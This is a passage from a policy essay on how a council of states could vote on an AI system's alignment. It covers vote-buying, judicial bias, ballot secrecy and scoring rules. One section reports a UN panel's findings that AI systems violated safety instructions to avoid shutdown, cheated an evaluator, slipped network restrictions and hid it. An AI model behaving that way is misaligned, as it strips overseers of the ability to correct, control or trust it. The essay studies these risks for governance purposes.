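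The evidence that the other donors punished countries for joining the whaling side is weaker. Their aid was already falling before the countries joined, so some governments may have turned to Japan because they were losing support elsewhere.

Strand and Tuman, and separately Miller and Dolšak, had already studied Japanese aid and whaling votes. Dippel reran both analyses and found that neither result held after standard adjustments, such as one for lasting differences between the countries that receive aid. Both earlier studies also covered only Japan's aid, so they could not compare it with aid from donors on the other side.

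A reward after a vote still doesn't prove that the vote would have been different without it. Donors may prefer to help like-minded countries, as Carter and Stone (2010) point out about UN voting. Dippel follows the same countries over time, so permanent friendships can't explain the result, but a new government might change its mind about whaling and move closer to Japan for the same reason. It also isn't suspicious in itself that landlocked Mongolia and Mali joined the whaling side, since Switzerland and Luxembourg, which are also landlocked, are on the other side.

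Testimony also helps to identify interest votes. Dominica's fisheries minister, Atherton Martin, resigned in 2000 and accused Japan of "international extortion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. In Dippel's data, Dominica agreed with Japan on every proposal from 1997 to 2006. In 2001, a Japanese fisheries official, Maseyuku Komatsu, told Australian television that Japan lacked military power, so "our means is diplomatic communication and Overseas Development Assistance", Inter Press Service reported.

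In 2010 the *Sunday Times* secretly filmed officials from governments that supported whaling. Outside the Beltway's *Japan Accused Of Bribing Nations To Lift Ban On Whaling* quotes the newspaper's report that officials admitted voting with Japan because of its aid, and that one was unsure whether his country had any whales. Japan denied buying votes. Environmental News Network's *Japanese Aid to Smaller Nations Coincides with Whaling Votes* reports earlier denials by Nicaragua and other new members, which said they had not sold their votes and had based them on good science. These denials may be true, but a government that had sold its vote would also deny it.

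An auditor who looked only at direct aid could miss payments made through international organisations. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *The Dirty Work-Hypothesis*, argue that major powers reward friendly countries directly but use international organisations when voters at home would dislike the recipient. They tested this with US aid, loans from the International Monetary Fund and Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015. US allies received more direct aid when they voted with the United States. Because the Security Council is a political body, the study shows how a state might pay for votes, but not how often states sell their judgment on technical questions.

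### What happens when the stake changes

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires exporters to respect an importing country's informed decision about whether to accept chemicals on the treaty's list. An expert committee recommends additions, which the member states must approve by consensus. The committee recommended chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, but the members first failed to agree on it in 2006. A few countries, including exporters such as Russia and Kazakhstan, have kept it off the list ever since, most recently at the 2025 conference. That conference accepted the committee's advice to list two pesticides, carbosulfan and fenthion, on which earlier conferences had failed to agree.

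Canada's position on chrysotile asbestos shows the effect of a stake unusually clearly. In 2011, when it still had an asbestos industry, Canada accepted that chrysotile met the criteria for listing but refused to join the consensus. It dropped its opposition in 2012, after Quebec's incoming premier promised to end asbestos mining, although the medical evidence had hardly changed. Because Canada had separated the factual question from the policy question, its refusal could not be mistaken for doubt about the science, as a bare no vote could have been.

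A change in the EU's rules on modified crops allows a rougher test. Since 2015, governments have been able to ban the growing of an authorised crop on their own territory. If they had opposed authorisation mainly to protect their own fields, many should have been willing to let other countries go ahead. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017) reports that by January 2017, 19 governments had used the new right for all or part of their territory, but EU governments still couldn't reach a decision on three types of maize. One was maize 1507, which they had already deadlocked over in 2014.

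This could mean that the opponents really thought the crops were unsafe, or that their voters objected to modified crops anywhere in Europe. It doesn't completely rule out self-interest, since farmers in a country with a ban might still have to compete with cheaper harvests from a neighbour.

### Judges who are supposed to be impartial

Appointing individuals and telling them to be impartial doesn't remove the problem. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has 15 permanent judges, each from a different country. A state with no judge of its nationality on the court can appoint one for the case. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, studied cases from 1946 to 2004 and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. Judges in those cases sided with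 their home or appointing state about 90% of the time, according to Ma and Guo (2017) in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*.

One can get an upper limit on accuracy from such a figure without knowing who deserved to win. Suppose each side has a judge who supports it 90% of the time. The judges must then disagree in at least 80% of cases, and in those cases only one can be right. Even if both are right whenever they agree, their average accuracy can't exceed 60%. In general, if each judge supports their own side with probability *v*, which is at least one half, their average accuracy is at most 1.5 − *v*. An auditor could apply this to two rival states that nearly always vote for their own developers and against each other's.

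Ma and Guo repeated the analysis for cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found strong evidence that judges favour their own states and states that share their country's main language. They also cite Il Ro Suh, who studied judges between 1922 and 1967. About 91% of judges appointed by a state for a single case supported that state, while about 70% of permanent judges from a country in the dispute supported their own country. A state that appoints a judge after a dispute begins can choose someone who already agrees with it, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that these judges changed their opinions out of loyalty.

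The pattern extends to cases that don't involve a judge's own country. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, estimated judges' positions from their divided votes up to January 2023 and compared them with their countries' positions in the General Assembly. The judges split along similar lines. Shared legal training or political values could produce this without government instructions.

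Individual judges sometimes depart from their country's position. In 2014 the International Court of Justice upheld Australia's case against Japanese whaling in the Antarctic by 12 votes to 4. The dissenters were the judges from Japan, France, Morocco and Somalia. The French judge dissented even though France had almost always voted against Japan in the International Whaling Commission.

### Votes against interest

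A vote that goes against a state's interest is better evidence than one that serves it. Let *h* be the probability that a state follows its evidence, and suppose that otherwise it votes yes because it gains from approval. The likelihood ratio of its yes vote is then

(*hp* + 1 − *h*) / (*h*(1 − *p*) + 1 − *h*).

If a state has a competence of 0.7 and an even chance of following its evidence, and otherwise votes yes out of national interest, its yes vote multiplies the odds that alignment is adequate by only 1.3. The figure is 2.3 for a state that certainly follows its evidence. A no vote from the first state still multiplies the odds of inadequacy by 2.3, because that state votes no only when it is following its evidence.

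If the leading country votes against a scale-up by its own company, the council should take the vote seriously. It should still check whether the country has a less obvious reason, such as a promise of help on another matter or a second company that would benefit from the delay.

### The 2026 UN votes on AI

The UN held two notable votes on AI in 2026, but neither is evidence of how states would judge alignment. In February the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of a new international scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. On 25 November its Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), relying on a Russian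 diplomat, gives 42.

Both votes concerned institutions, so they can show only how blocs of states line up. The November draft supported the scientific panel and affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. No EU member had voted against the panel in February. In November, however, Ireland objected on the EU's behalf that the draft would influence a separate UN process before proper discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies.

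The two sides also disagreed about motives. The Russian diplomat suggested that some opponents didn't want to commit to helping developing countries or express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. Zambia, which might have been expected to welcome such commitments, abstained because poorer countries lacked secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue on AI.

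The same committee approved a resolution on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to 3. According to EconoTimes, the United States said it couldn't support the text because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. Few people would read that vote as an American assessment of dust storms, and a vote on AI can depend on something equally unrelated to AI.

These votes could still serve as a baseline. If a later vote on adequacy divided states in much the same way as the November resolution, an auditor would have reason to ask whether the states had judged the system or followed their blocs. Two votes are too few to show how states usually divide, so the baseline should also include votes on other subjects.

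### Auditing a vote on adequacy

An auditor of a council's vote could work through these steps:

1. Before the vote, publish the independent experts' estimate of the risk, including their doubts and disagreements. A label such as "favourable" is not enough.
2. Record what each state would gain or lose if the system worked and if it failed. Ask several ministries, since they may disagree.
3. Ask each state in advance what evidence would change its vote.
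4. Identify the states whose interests conflict with the experts' advice, and measure agreement with the experts among those states only.
5. Check whether a state's departures from the advice nearly always favour its own side, and whether it is equally strict or lenient when it has no stake. With fewer than about ten votes of each kind, treat a difference as a reason to ask questions.
6. Look for changes in aid, loans, trade terms and access to AI from two years before the vote to at least three years after it. Include payments through international lenders, and check the opponents of the scale-up as well as its supporters.
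7. Compare the split with the same states' votes on unrelated subjects.
8. If the vote was unanimous, check for a shared source or outside pressure.
9. Recalculate the probability of adequacy after giving doubtful votes less weight. If it falls below the council's standard of proof, get new evidence from assessors with no stake in the result. Don't simply strike out the votes, because some of the suspected states may have been honest.

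## Who should vote, and whether ballots should be secret

An audit detects interest votes only after states have cast them. A council could prevent some of them by changing who votes or who can see the ballots. The two choices affect each other, because a vote with a name on it is easier to audit but also easier to buy.

### Four ways to assign the decision

| Arrangement | Who can press the voter | Who answers for the result | Where national interest re-enters |
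|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed delegates vote | Their own government, and any state with influence over it | Governments | The instructions |
| National experts vote in a personal capacity | Whoever nominates them, employs them or may employ them next | The experts, mostly to their own profession | Nomination, reappointment and later careers |
| An independent panel finds the facts and states decide | The panel's appointers and funders on the facts, other states on the decision | The panel for the facts, governments for the decision | The choice of panel members, and the states' freedom to ignore them |
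| The panel's finding binds unless states overturn it | Anyone who can reach the panel, since its finding now decides | Mainly the panel, which governments can blame | Appointments, and the vote to overturn |

A delegate who votes on government instructions has little room for judgment. Suppose a country's safety institute considers a system's alignment inadequate, but its trade ministry wants the scale-up. If the ministry wins the argument at home, the delegate votes yes, and the vote doesn't reflect the institute's evidence. The advantage of instructing delegates is that other members can hold a government to a vote it cast itself.

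Experts who vote in a personal capacity are free to ignore their governments, but international judges usually side with the states that appointed them. How judges are selected seems to matter. In ski jumping, where officials chose Olympic judges centrally, those who favoured their compatriots were less likely to be chosen. Such judges were more likely to be chosen in figure skating, where national federations made the selection. A treaty could have a central body select its experts for one term only, so that no government could reward a loyal vote with reappointment, though a government could still reward it with a good job afterwards.

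### The UN's forty experts

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the best existing example of experts who report without government approval. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025). The Secretary-General proposes the whole list of members, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

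Governments argued over the panel's independence. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations and to give the panel some administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

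National interest could still enter through the appointments. More than 2,600 people applied, and over 98% had to be turned down. Three UN bodies screened them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and one of the three, the UN's digital office, also coordinates the panel's secretariat. Members serve "in a personal capacity", but that evidently didn't reassure the United States or Ukraine. The United States, which voted against the appointments, objected to "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, the Inquirer reported. Its delegate also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International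 Scientific Panel*.

The resolution has no rule on whether members can serve a second term, but it lets the Assembly reconsider the panel's mandate at a review in 2027, before the first members' terms end. Members who want the panel to survive have some reason to avoid offending too many governments, although there is no sign so far that they have held back.

Both rich and poor countries wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, but by Oweke's count, four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have kept anyone with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, while allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. This seems better for a body that judges adequacy, because company engineers may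 know things about frontier systems that nobody else does, and they can explain them without having a vote.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticise the panel for publishing no declarations of its members' interests. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't disclose the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues don't consider this evidence of capture. They point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports.

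### What the panel says about safety

In July 2026 a preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI were lacking. To avoid being shut down, AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests, and leading systems were getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The panel said that researchers had not yet solved the problem of ensuring that AI agents (systems that can plan and act on their own) behave as intended, don't deceive evaluators and remain controllable.

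In September the panel examined an incident that took place between May and July 2026. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Stopping this incident did not show that people could control more capable agents.

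These findings would make a council more cautious about a scale-up, but they don't show how likely a failure is. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its summary of the September brief, the panel gives no probability of a severe loss of control and offers options instead of recommendations. The brief says that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to this framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the incident was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and that the companies' liability is reason enough to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

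The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but its July report represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. A report like this can hide a split that would change a vote. Suppose 30 of the 40 members put the chance of a listed failure at 1% and the other ten put it at 20%. The median is 1% and the average is 5.75%. A state that accepts a risk of up to 5% would approve if it used the median and refuse if it used the average. The panel could solve this by publishing each member's estimate, with or without names.

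A council also couldn't use the panel as it stands. The resolution limits the panel to assessing existing research outside the military domain and gives it no right to test unreleased systems. Its September brief relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR (an organisation that evaluates AI systems) and wider research, so its 40 members may have far fewer than 40 independent sources of evidence.

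### Summaries that governments approve

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. They help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists still assess the evidence and write the full report.

A government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dismiss the science later. But it has also had a chance to press for weaker wording, so national interest can affect how the facts are stated as well as what is decided. Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

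The IPCC's assessment cycles take six to seven years. According to the UN's AI panel, one study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double at least ten times during one IPCC cycle. But writing and review take up most of a cycle, and governments could approve a two-page finding on a single AI system much faster.

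The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested, as a compromise, that a separate advisory council could review the experts' annual report and add notes to it. In a vote on adequacy, governments could likewise attach objections to the panel's estimate but not change it.

### Findings that bind unless states overturn them

If states only have to consider a panel's finding, they can ignore it, as members of UNESCO's World Heritage Committee often did with unfavourable advice. A treaty could instead make the finding binding unless enough states vote to overturn it. The number of votes required would determine whether the panel has any power.

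Take the nine states from the earlier example, in which four always approve, two always refuse and three vote on evidence that is right 70% of the time. Add a panel that is right 90% of the time and errs independently of them. If five states can overturn either verdict, the panel makes no difference, because whichever side has a majority gets its way. Requiring more votes gives the panel real influence:

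| Votes needed to overturn | Inadequate systems approved | Adequate systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Five for either verdict | 66% | 97% |
| Seven for either verdict | 12% | 93% |
| Seven to overturn a refusal, four to overturn an approval | 4.6% | 74% |

The last rule suits a council that fears wrongful approval most. The four supporters need all three honest states to agree with them to approve a scale-up that the panel rejects, but the two opponents can block one that the panel accepts if any two honest states have doubts.

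States that can't easily overturn a finding will take more interest in who makes it. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States objected to how the WTO's appeals body worked and blocked appointments to it. By December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new cases. A treaty with binding findings therefore needs a way to keep seats filled when one state objects, for example by letting members stay until they are replaced.

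### How to buy a vote for almost nothing

Secret ballots make it harder to enforce threats and bribes, since a state paid to vote yes can vote no without the payer finding out. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that open voting can be more vulnerable to bribery than one might expect.

Suppose all nine states would lose 100 units each from a scale-up, and approval needs eight votes. An outside power that wants it offers each state 1 unit for voting yes, plus another 100 if that vote turns out to be decisive. A state considering the offer has three cases to think about:

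- If fewer than seven of the others vote yes, the proposal fails anyway, so the state gains 1 by voting yes.
- If all eight others vote yes, the proposal passes anyway, and again the state gains 1 by voting yes.
- If exactly seven others vote yes, its own yes vote brings approval and a loss of 100, but the outside power pays it 101.

Voting yes is better in every case, so all nine states vote yes. The result is 9–0, so no single vote is decisive. The outside power pays 9 units in total, and the nine states together lose 900 units from the decision.

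Requiring five votes instead of eight wouldn't change the price, but requiring unanimity would raise it to 909 units, because every vote would then be decisive. A secret ballot also raises the price, because the outside power can tie its payments only to the outcome. It would have to compensate eight states in full, for about 800 units, or five states if approval needed five votes.

The scheme works best if there is only one buyer and voters trust the buyer's promises and care about the outcome but not about how they themselves vote. An earlier draft, Dal Bó (2004), considers what happens when voters also answer to people at home. Let θ be the harm that approval does to each state, and φ the political damage from being seen to vote for it. If *k* of *n* states must approve, an open vote costs the buyer the smaller of *k*(θ + φ) and *n*φ. A secret vote costs *k*(θ + φ) if citizens blame every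 government for a bad result. If eight of nine states must approve, an open vote costs as much as a secret one only if the political damage is at least eight times the harm.

Open voting does let citizens remove the governments that voted badly and keep the others. Dal Bó therefore recommends it where voters face strong and well-informed scrutiny. But a government may be popular at home because it voted for its own country's AI company. In that case φ is negative, and publishing the vote makes the government easier to buy.

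Buyers can also offer small, visible bribes to more voters than they need. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes an optimal scheme of this kind and suggests that it could apply to expert committees such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A secret ballot also doesn't help much if voters doubt that it is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that an offer of money can weaken voters' confidence in secrecy. A small country that expects a great power's intelligence service to find out how it voted may vote as though the ballot were open.

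Very small councils can't have secret ballots. In the two-member council of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, each member could work out the other's vote from its own vote and the total. With nine members, a unanimous tally still reveals everyone's vote, so a council of that size should publish only whether the proposal passed.

### Experts who want to look competent

Open ballots can also distort the votes of experts who have not been bribed. In *Decision Making in Committees* (2007), the economist Gilat Levy modelled committee members who care about their reputation for ability. If the public sees only the outcome, members tend to follow any bias already in the rules. For example, they vote against a reform more often when it needs a supermajority.

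If approval needs eight of nine votes and ballots are secret, an approval still shows that almost everyone voted yes, so a disaster would embarrass nearly all of them. A refusal takes only two no votes, and outsiders can't tell whose they were. Members who fear blame will therefore lean towards no. If votes are open, an expert can impress people by contradicting the expected answer and being right, which makes approval of reforms more likely. Levy finds that secrecy may still produce better decisions when it is combined with the right voting rule. A council that chose secret expert ballots might need a lower required count than it would with open ones, because secrecy and a high required count both make refusal more likely.

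Dal Bó noted in 2004 that votes were secret at the European Central Bank and the German Bundesbank, whose board members represent countries or areas, and public at the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve. This fits the idea that secrecy protects members from pressure at home, but five banks are only weak evidence for it.

More informative evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, where members of the interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public, eventually with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) compared what members said before and after. Less experienced members seemed to prepare more thoroughly but also to conform more, and the benefit from better preparation appeared to outweigh the harm from conformity. The change concerned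 publication of the debate, not the votes, but it suggests that people behave differently even if the public won't read their words for years.

### When skating judges became anonymous

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, figure skating's international federation tried to curb corruption by no longer revealing which judge had given which mark. The reasoning was that judges would stop making bargains if they couldn't prove to each other that they had kept them. But outsiders could no longer check individual judges for bias.

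Zitzewitz (2014) tested which effect was stronger in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* Researchers can't tell directly from anonymous marks whether a judge favoured a compatriot, but they can tell whether skaters score better when a judge from their own country is on the panel. This advantage reflects both the judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge obtained from others. According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, the data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 and 23 from 2002 to 2004.

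The home-country advantage grew slightly after the reform. Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's scores again, and the federation ended anonymous judging in 2016.

The federation had changed several rules at once, so anonymity may not explain the whole increase. The result is still evidence against secrecy as a general cure for national bias. A judge who wants a compatriot to win doesn't need a bribe to favor them, and secrecy only removes the risk of embarrassment. The same is largely true of a government that wants its own company to succeed. Secrecy helps voters who want to be honest but are under pressure, so its value depends on how many such voters there are.

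### Recusal when every expert has a stake

A council could bar states from voting on systems in which they have a direct interest. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt recusal rules for its members, enforced by a standing committee.

One objection to excluding states with an interest is that they are also the ones that know most about AI. According to the UN panel, American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Suppose the council excludes two states that are each right 90% of the time when they judge honestly, and keeps seven that are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the seven would be right only 71% of the time.

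Countries that are behind in AI have a stake too. In Forethought's proposed project, every voting country would own a share of the venture, so a strict recusal rule would leave nobody to vote.

It would be better to let interested states take part in the hearing but not in the factual vote. The developer's home country and its main rival would both hand over their test logs and answer questions, and each would have a reason to find errors in the other's case. If this raised the accuracy of each of the other seven states from 60% to 80%, their majority would be right 97% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. Nobody knows whether the hearing would help that much, and the errors would be less independent than assumed because all seven states would rely on the same two sources.

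Some stakes seem to distort votes more than others. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) found that committee members with financial ties only to the company behind a drug were more likely to vote for it, while members who also had ties to that company's competitors showed no clear bias. A council might therefore start by recusing states whose gain depends on one developer. But a country with several competing AI companies could still favour all of them over foreign ones.

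Leading states may refuse to join if they can't vote on their own systems. They could keep their vote on the policy question, where national interests are a legitimate consideration, and give up only their vote on the probability of failure.

### Matching the arrangement to the threat

| Main threat | Who should judge the facts | Ballot and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful state bribes or threatens others | Experts or states, with at least nine voters | Secret; announce only the outcome |
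| Governments favour their own developers | An independent panel, with seven of nine states needed to overturn a refusal | Open, with reasons; interested states give evidence but don't vote on the facts |
| Experts stay loyal to whoever nominated them | Experts chosen by a central body for a single term | Open, so that outsiders can check for bias |
| Companies influence the experts | A panel without employees or shareholders of the affected developers | Open; published declarations of interest |
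| Experts protect their reputations | A panel whose members each write down an estimate before discussion | Estimates published at once, names some years later |
| States ignore a decision they dislike | A panel for the facts, then instructed delegates for the policy decision | Open on policy, so that governments answer for their votes |

Secret ballots discourage bribery but make national bias harder to detect. A council that faces both problems could keep votes secret from governments and the public, let a small audit office see who cast each vote, and publish the names after ten years. The delay would make bribes less attractive because a briber would have to wait ten years to check the vote, whereas Japan's extra aid to countries that joined the whaling side arrived within two. The audit office would become a target for spies, so it should store the names offline and separately from the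 states' evidence.

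## Rewarding accurate assessments

Choosing voters carefully and keeping their ballots secret can make it safer to be honest, but neither gives anyone an incentive to be accurate. A council could try to create that incentive by paying states, or the experts who advise them, for estimates that turn out to be right.

### Why the truth scores best

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a rule as *proper* if forecasters who report what they believe expect no other report to earn more, and *strictly proper* if they expect every other report to earn less.

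Some natural formulas fail this test. Suppose a state earns $1 million times the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and it believes alignment is 60% likely to be adequate. It expects $520,000 if it reports 60% and $600,000 if it reports 100%, so it has an incentive to exaggerate.

The quadratic score, or Brier score, fixes this by squaring the error. It goes back to Glenn Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950, according to *Forecasting* (2020). Let *x* be the probability of adequacy that a state believes, *f* the probability it reports, and *M* the maximum reward. The state receives *M*[1 − (1 − *f*)²] if alignment proves adequate and *M*(1 − *f*²) if it doesn't. On average it expects

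*M*[1 − *x*(1 − *x*) − (*f* − *x*)²].

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *f* = *x*, so a state does best by reporting what it believes. A state that believes the probability is 0.4 but reports 0.9 reduces its expected reward by 0.5², or a quarter of the maximum, from 76% of *M* to 51%.

### How large the reward would have to be

This assumes that the state cares only about its score. Suppose it also expects a national gain *G* from approval, given what it stands to win or lose, and a false report has a chance *t* of tipping the vote. Honesty pays only if

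*M* ≥ *tG* / (*f* − *x*)².

If approval is worth $100 billion to a state and a false report has a 20% chance of tipping the vote, lying is worth $20 billion. A maximum reward of at least $80 billion would then deter a state from raising its estimate from 0.4 to 0.9. But if the standard is 0.99, a state that believes 0.94 needs only a small lie, and deterring it would take a maximum reward of $8 trillion. The necessary reward grows without limit as the state's belief approaches the standard. The $100 billion is only an illustration, but a lasting lead in AI could easily be worth more than that to a government, and no council could promise such rewards to nine members.

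The small lie matters because it turns a 6% risk of failure into a 1% risk. Under a logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability a state gave to what happened, the penalty for the small lie is about a thirteenth of the penalty for the large one, instead of a hundredth. However, a state that reported certainty and was wrong would owe an infinite amount.

A council could instead cancel the national gain. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall that belongs to the forecaster's relative. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, which removes the reason to lie, even near the threshold. To also make forecasters willing to take part whatever they believe, the payment may have to be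 as large as the gap between their best and worst results. For the state in the example, that gap would be about $100 billion.

The mayor also has to know how much the forecaster gains from the decision. If a council pays a quadratic score of up to $100 billion but underestimates a state's gain by $1 billion, the state can profit by shifting its estimate by up to ten percentage points. Governments also have good reason to hide their gains. Boutilier recommends asking experts whose interests are small or close to the decision-maker's. This favours paying individual specialists, for whom a few thousand dollars matters, though a government could offer them more than the council does to side with it.

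### A refusal leaves nothing to score

If the council refuses a scale-up, nobody learns whether the system would have failed. Paying states for accuracy only after approvals can give them a reason to lie, even if they have no stake in the scale-up. A state that believes alignment is 40% likely to be adequate earns nothing if its honest report leads to a refusal, but it expects 41% of the maximum reward if it reports 99% and the council approves.

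A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a state warns that a safeguard will fail and the developer repairs it, the warning looks wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a probability conditional on whatever action links the forecast to the outcome. On the sample ballot, for example, states estimate how likely a failure is if the scale-up goes ahead with the safeguards in the annex. But Boeken and colleagues prove that even then, ordinary scoring rules generally fail to produce correct forecasts, because the forecast can influence which action people take.

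*Decision markets*, in which experts forecast the results of each possible action, deal with this by choosing partly at random. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) explains that every action must have some chance of being taken, with rewards scaled up for less likely actions. A council would therefore sometimes have to approve a system it considered unsafe. Even if it approved only 1% of such systems, it would approve over twenty times as many inadequate systems as nine honest, independent states would under an eight-vote rule. Lowering that chance would make the rewards more erratic, because the council would have to pay far more whenever it took the unlikely action.

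A separate problem is that states expecting no payment after a catastrophe have an incentive to report that alignment is certainly adequate, whatever they believe. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) compares this to asking employees whether their firm will go bankrupt. If they get paid only when the firm survives, they have an incentive to report no risk at all.

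In principle, the council could pay in advance. With a quadratic score, a state that reported a 40% chance of no failure would receive 84% of the maximum reward immediately and repay 20% if no failure occurred. One that reported 99% would receive 2% immediately and another 98% if no failure occurred. Honest reporting would again maximize the expected reward, provided that the state values money before a disaster as much as money after a success. But this works only for approved scale-ups, and the sums would still be small compared with the national stakes. A government that expected a catastrophe would probably care more about preventing it than about the reward.

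### Forecasting what the council can check

A council could use checkable predictions, such as whether a safeguard will survive a month of attacks or how many incidents existing systems will cause, to reward states for accuracy as well as to measure their competence. Wang and Pfeiffer propose a version of this in which the decision-maker holds back some evidence and experts forecast what it will show. A council could have a separate team test the system after the states had submitted their estimates. The states would be rewarded whether or not the council approved the system, so the council would never have to approve one at random.

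Scoring states against a held-back test instead of adequacy itself weakens their incentive to report honestly. Suppose a state's evidence and the test are each right 70% of the time, and adequacy and inadequacy are equally likely at the outset. A state with a favourable finding expects the test to be favourable with probability 0.58, and one with an unfavourable finding expects 0.42. Reporting the wrong finding lowers a state's expected reward by only (0.58 − 0.42)², or 2.6% of the maximum. If the council could observe adequacy itself, the same false report would lower it by 16% of the maximum.

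A council doesn't have to run every test. Lehmann notes that a proper score keeps its incentives even if the forecaster knows the forecast will be checked only with some probability. The council could collect forecasts on fifty expensive tests, run five chosen at random, and make the rewards ten times as large.

The best evidence on whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to catastrophic risk comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted both short-term events and threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. Favouring the most accurate short-term forecasters therefore wouldn't clearly support either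 the optimists or the pessimists. Skill might still carry over, but the tournament can't show whether it does because nobody knows the right answers to the long-term questions.

Forecasters also did badly on AI. By July 2025, AI had achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, though the median was no more accurate than simply extending current trends.

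The tournament also asked people to predict each other's forecasts, and this measure gives a different impression. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Someone with typical views can predict others well just by assuming that they agree, so these figures don't show that people who understand their opponents worry less, and the pessimists may have been unusual without being wrong.

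### Scoring states against each other

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for cases such as product reviews, where there is no verified outcome to check reports against. The organiser uses one person's report to predict another's, and pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction is.

In the nine-state example, each state has evidence that is right 70% of the time. If a state reports a favourable finding, the council predicts with probability 0.58 that another state, chosen at random, will also report one. If the first state reports an unfavourable finding, the council lowers the probability that the other state's will be favourable to 0.42. The council then pays the first state the quadratic score of that prediction.

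| Reports | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| All nine states are honest | 75.6% |
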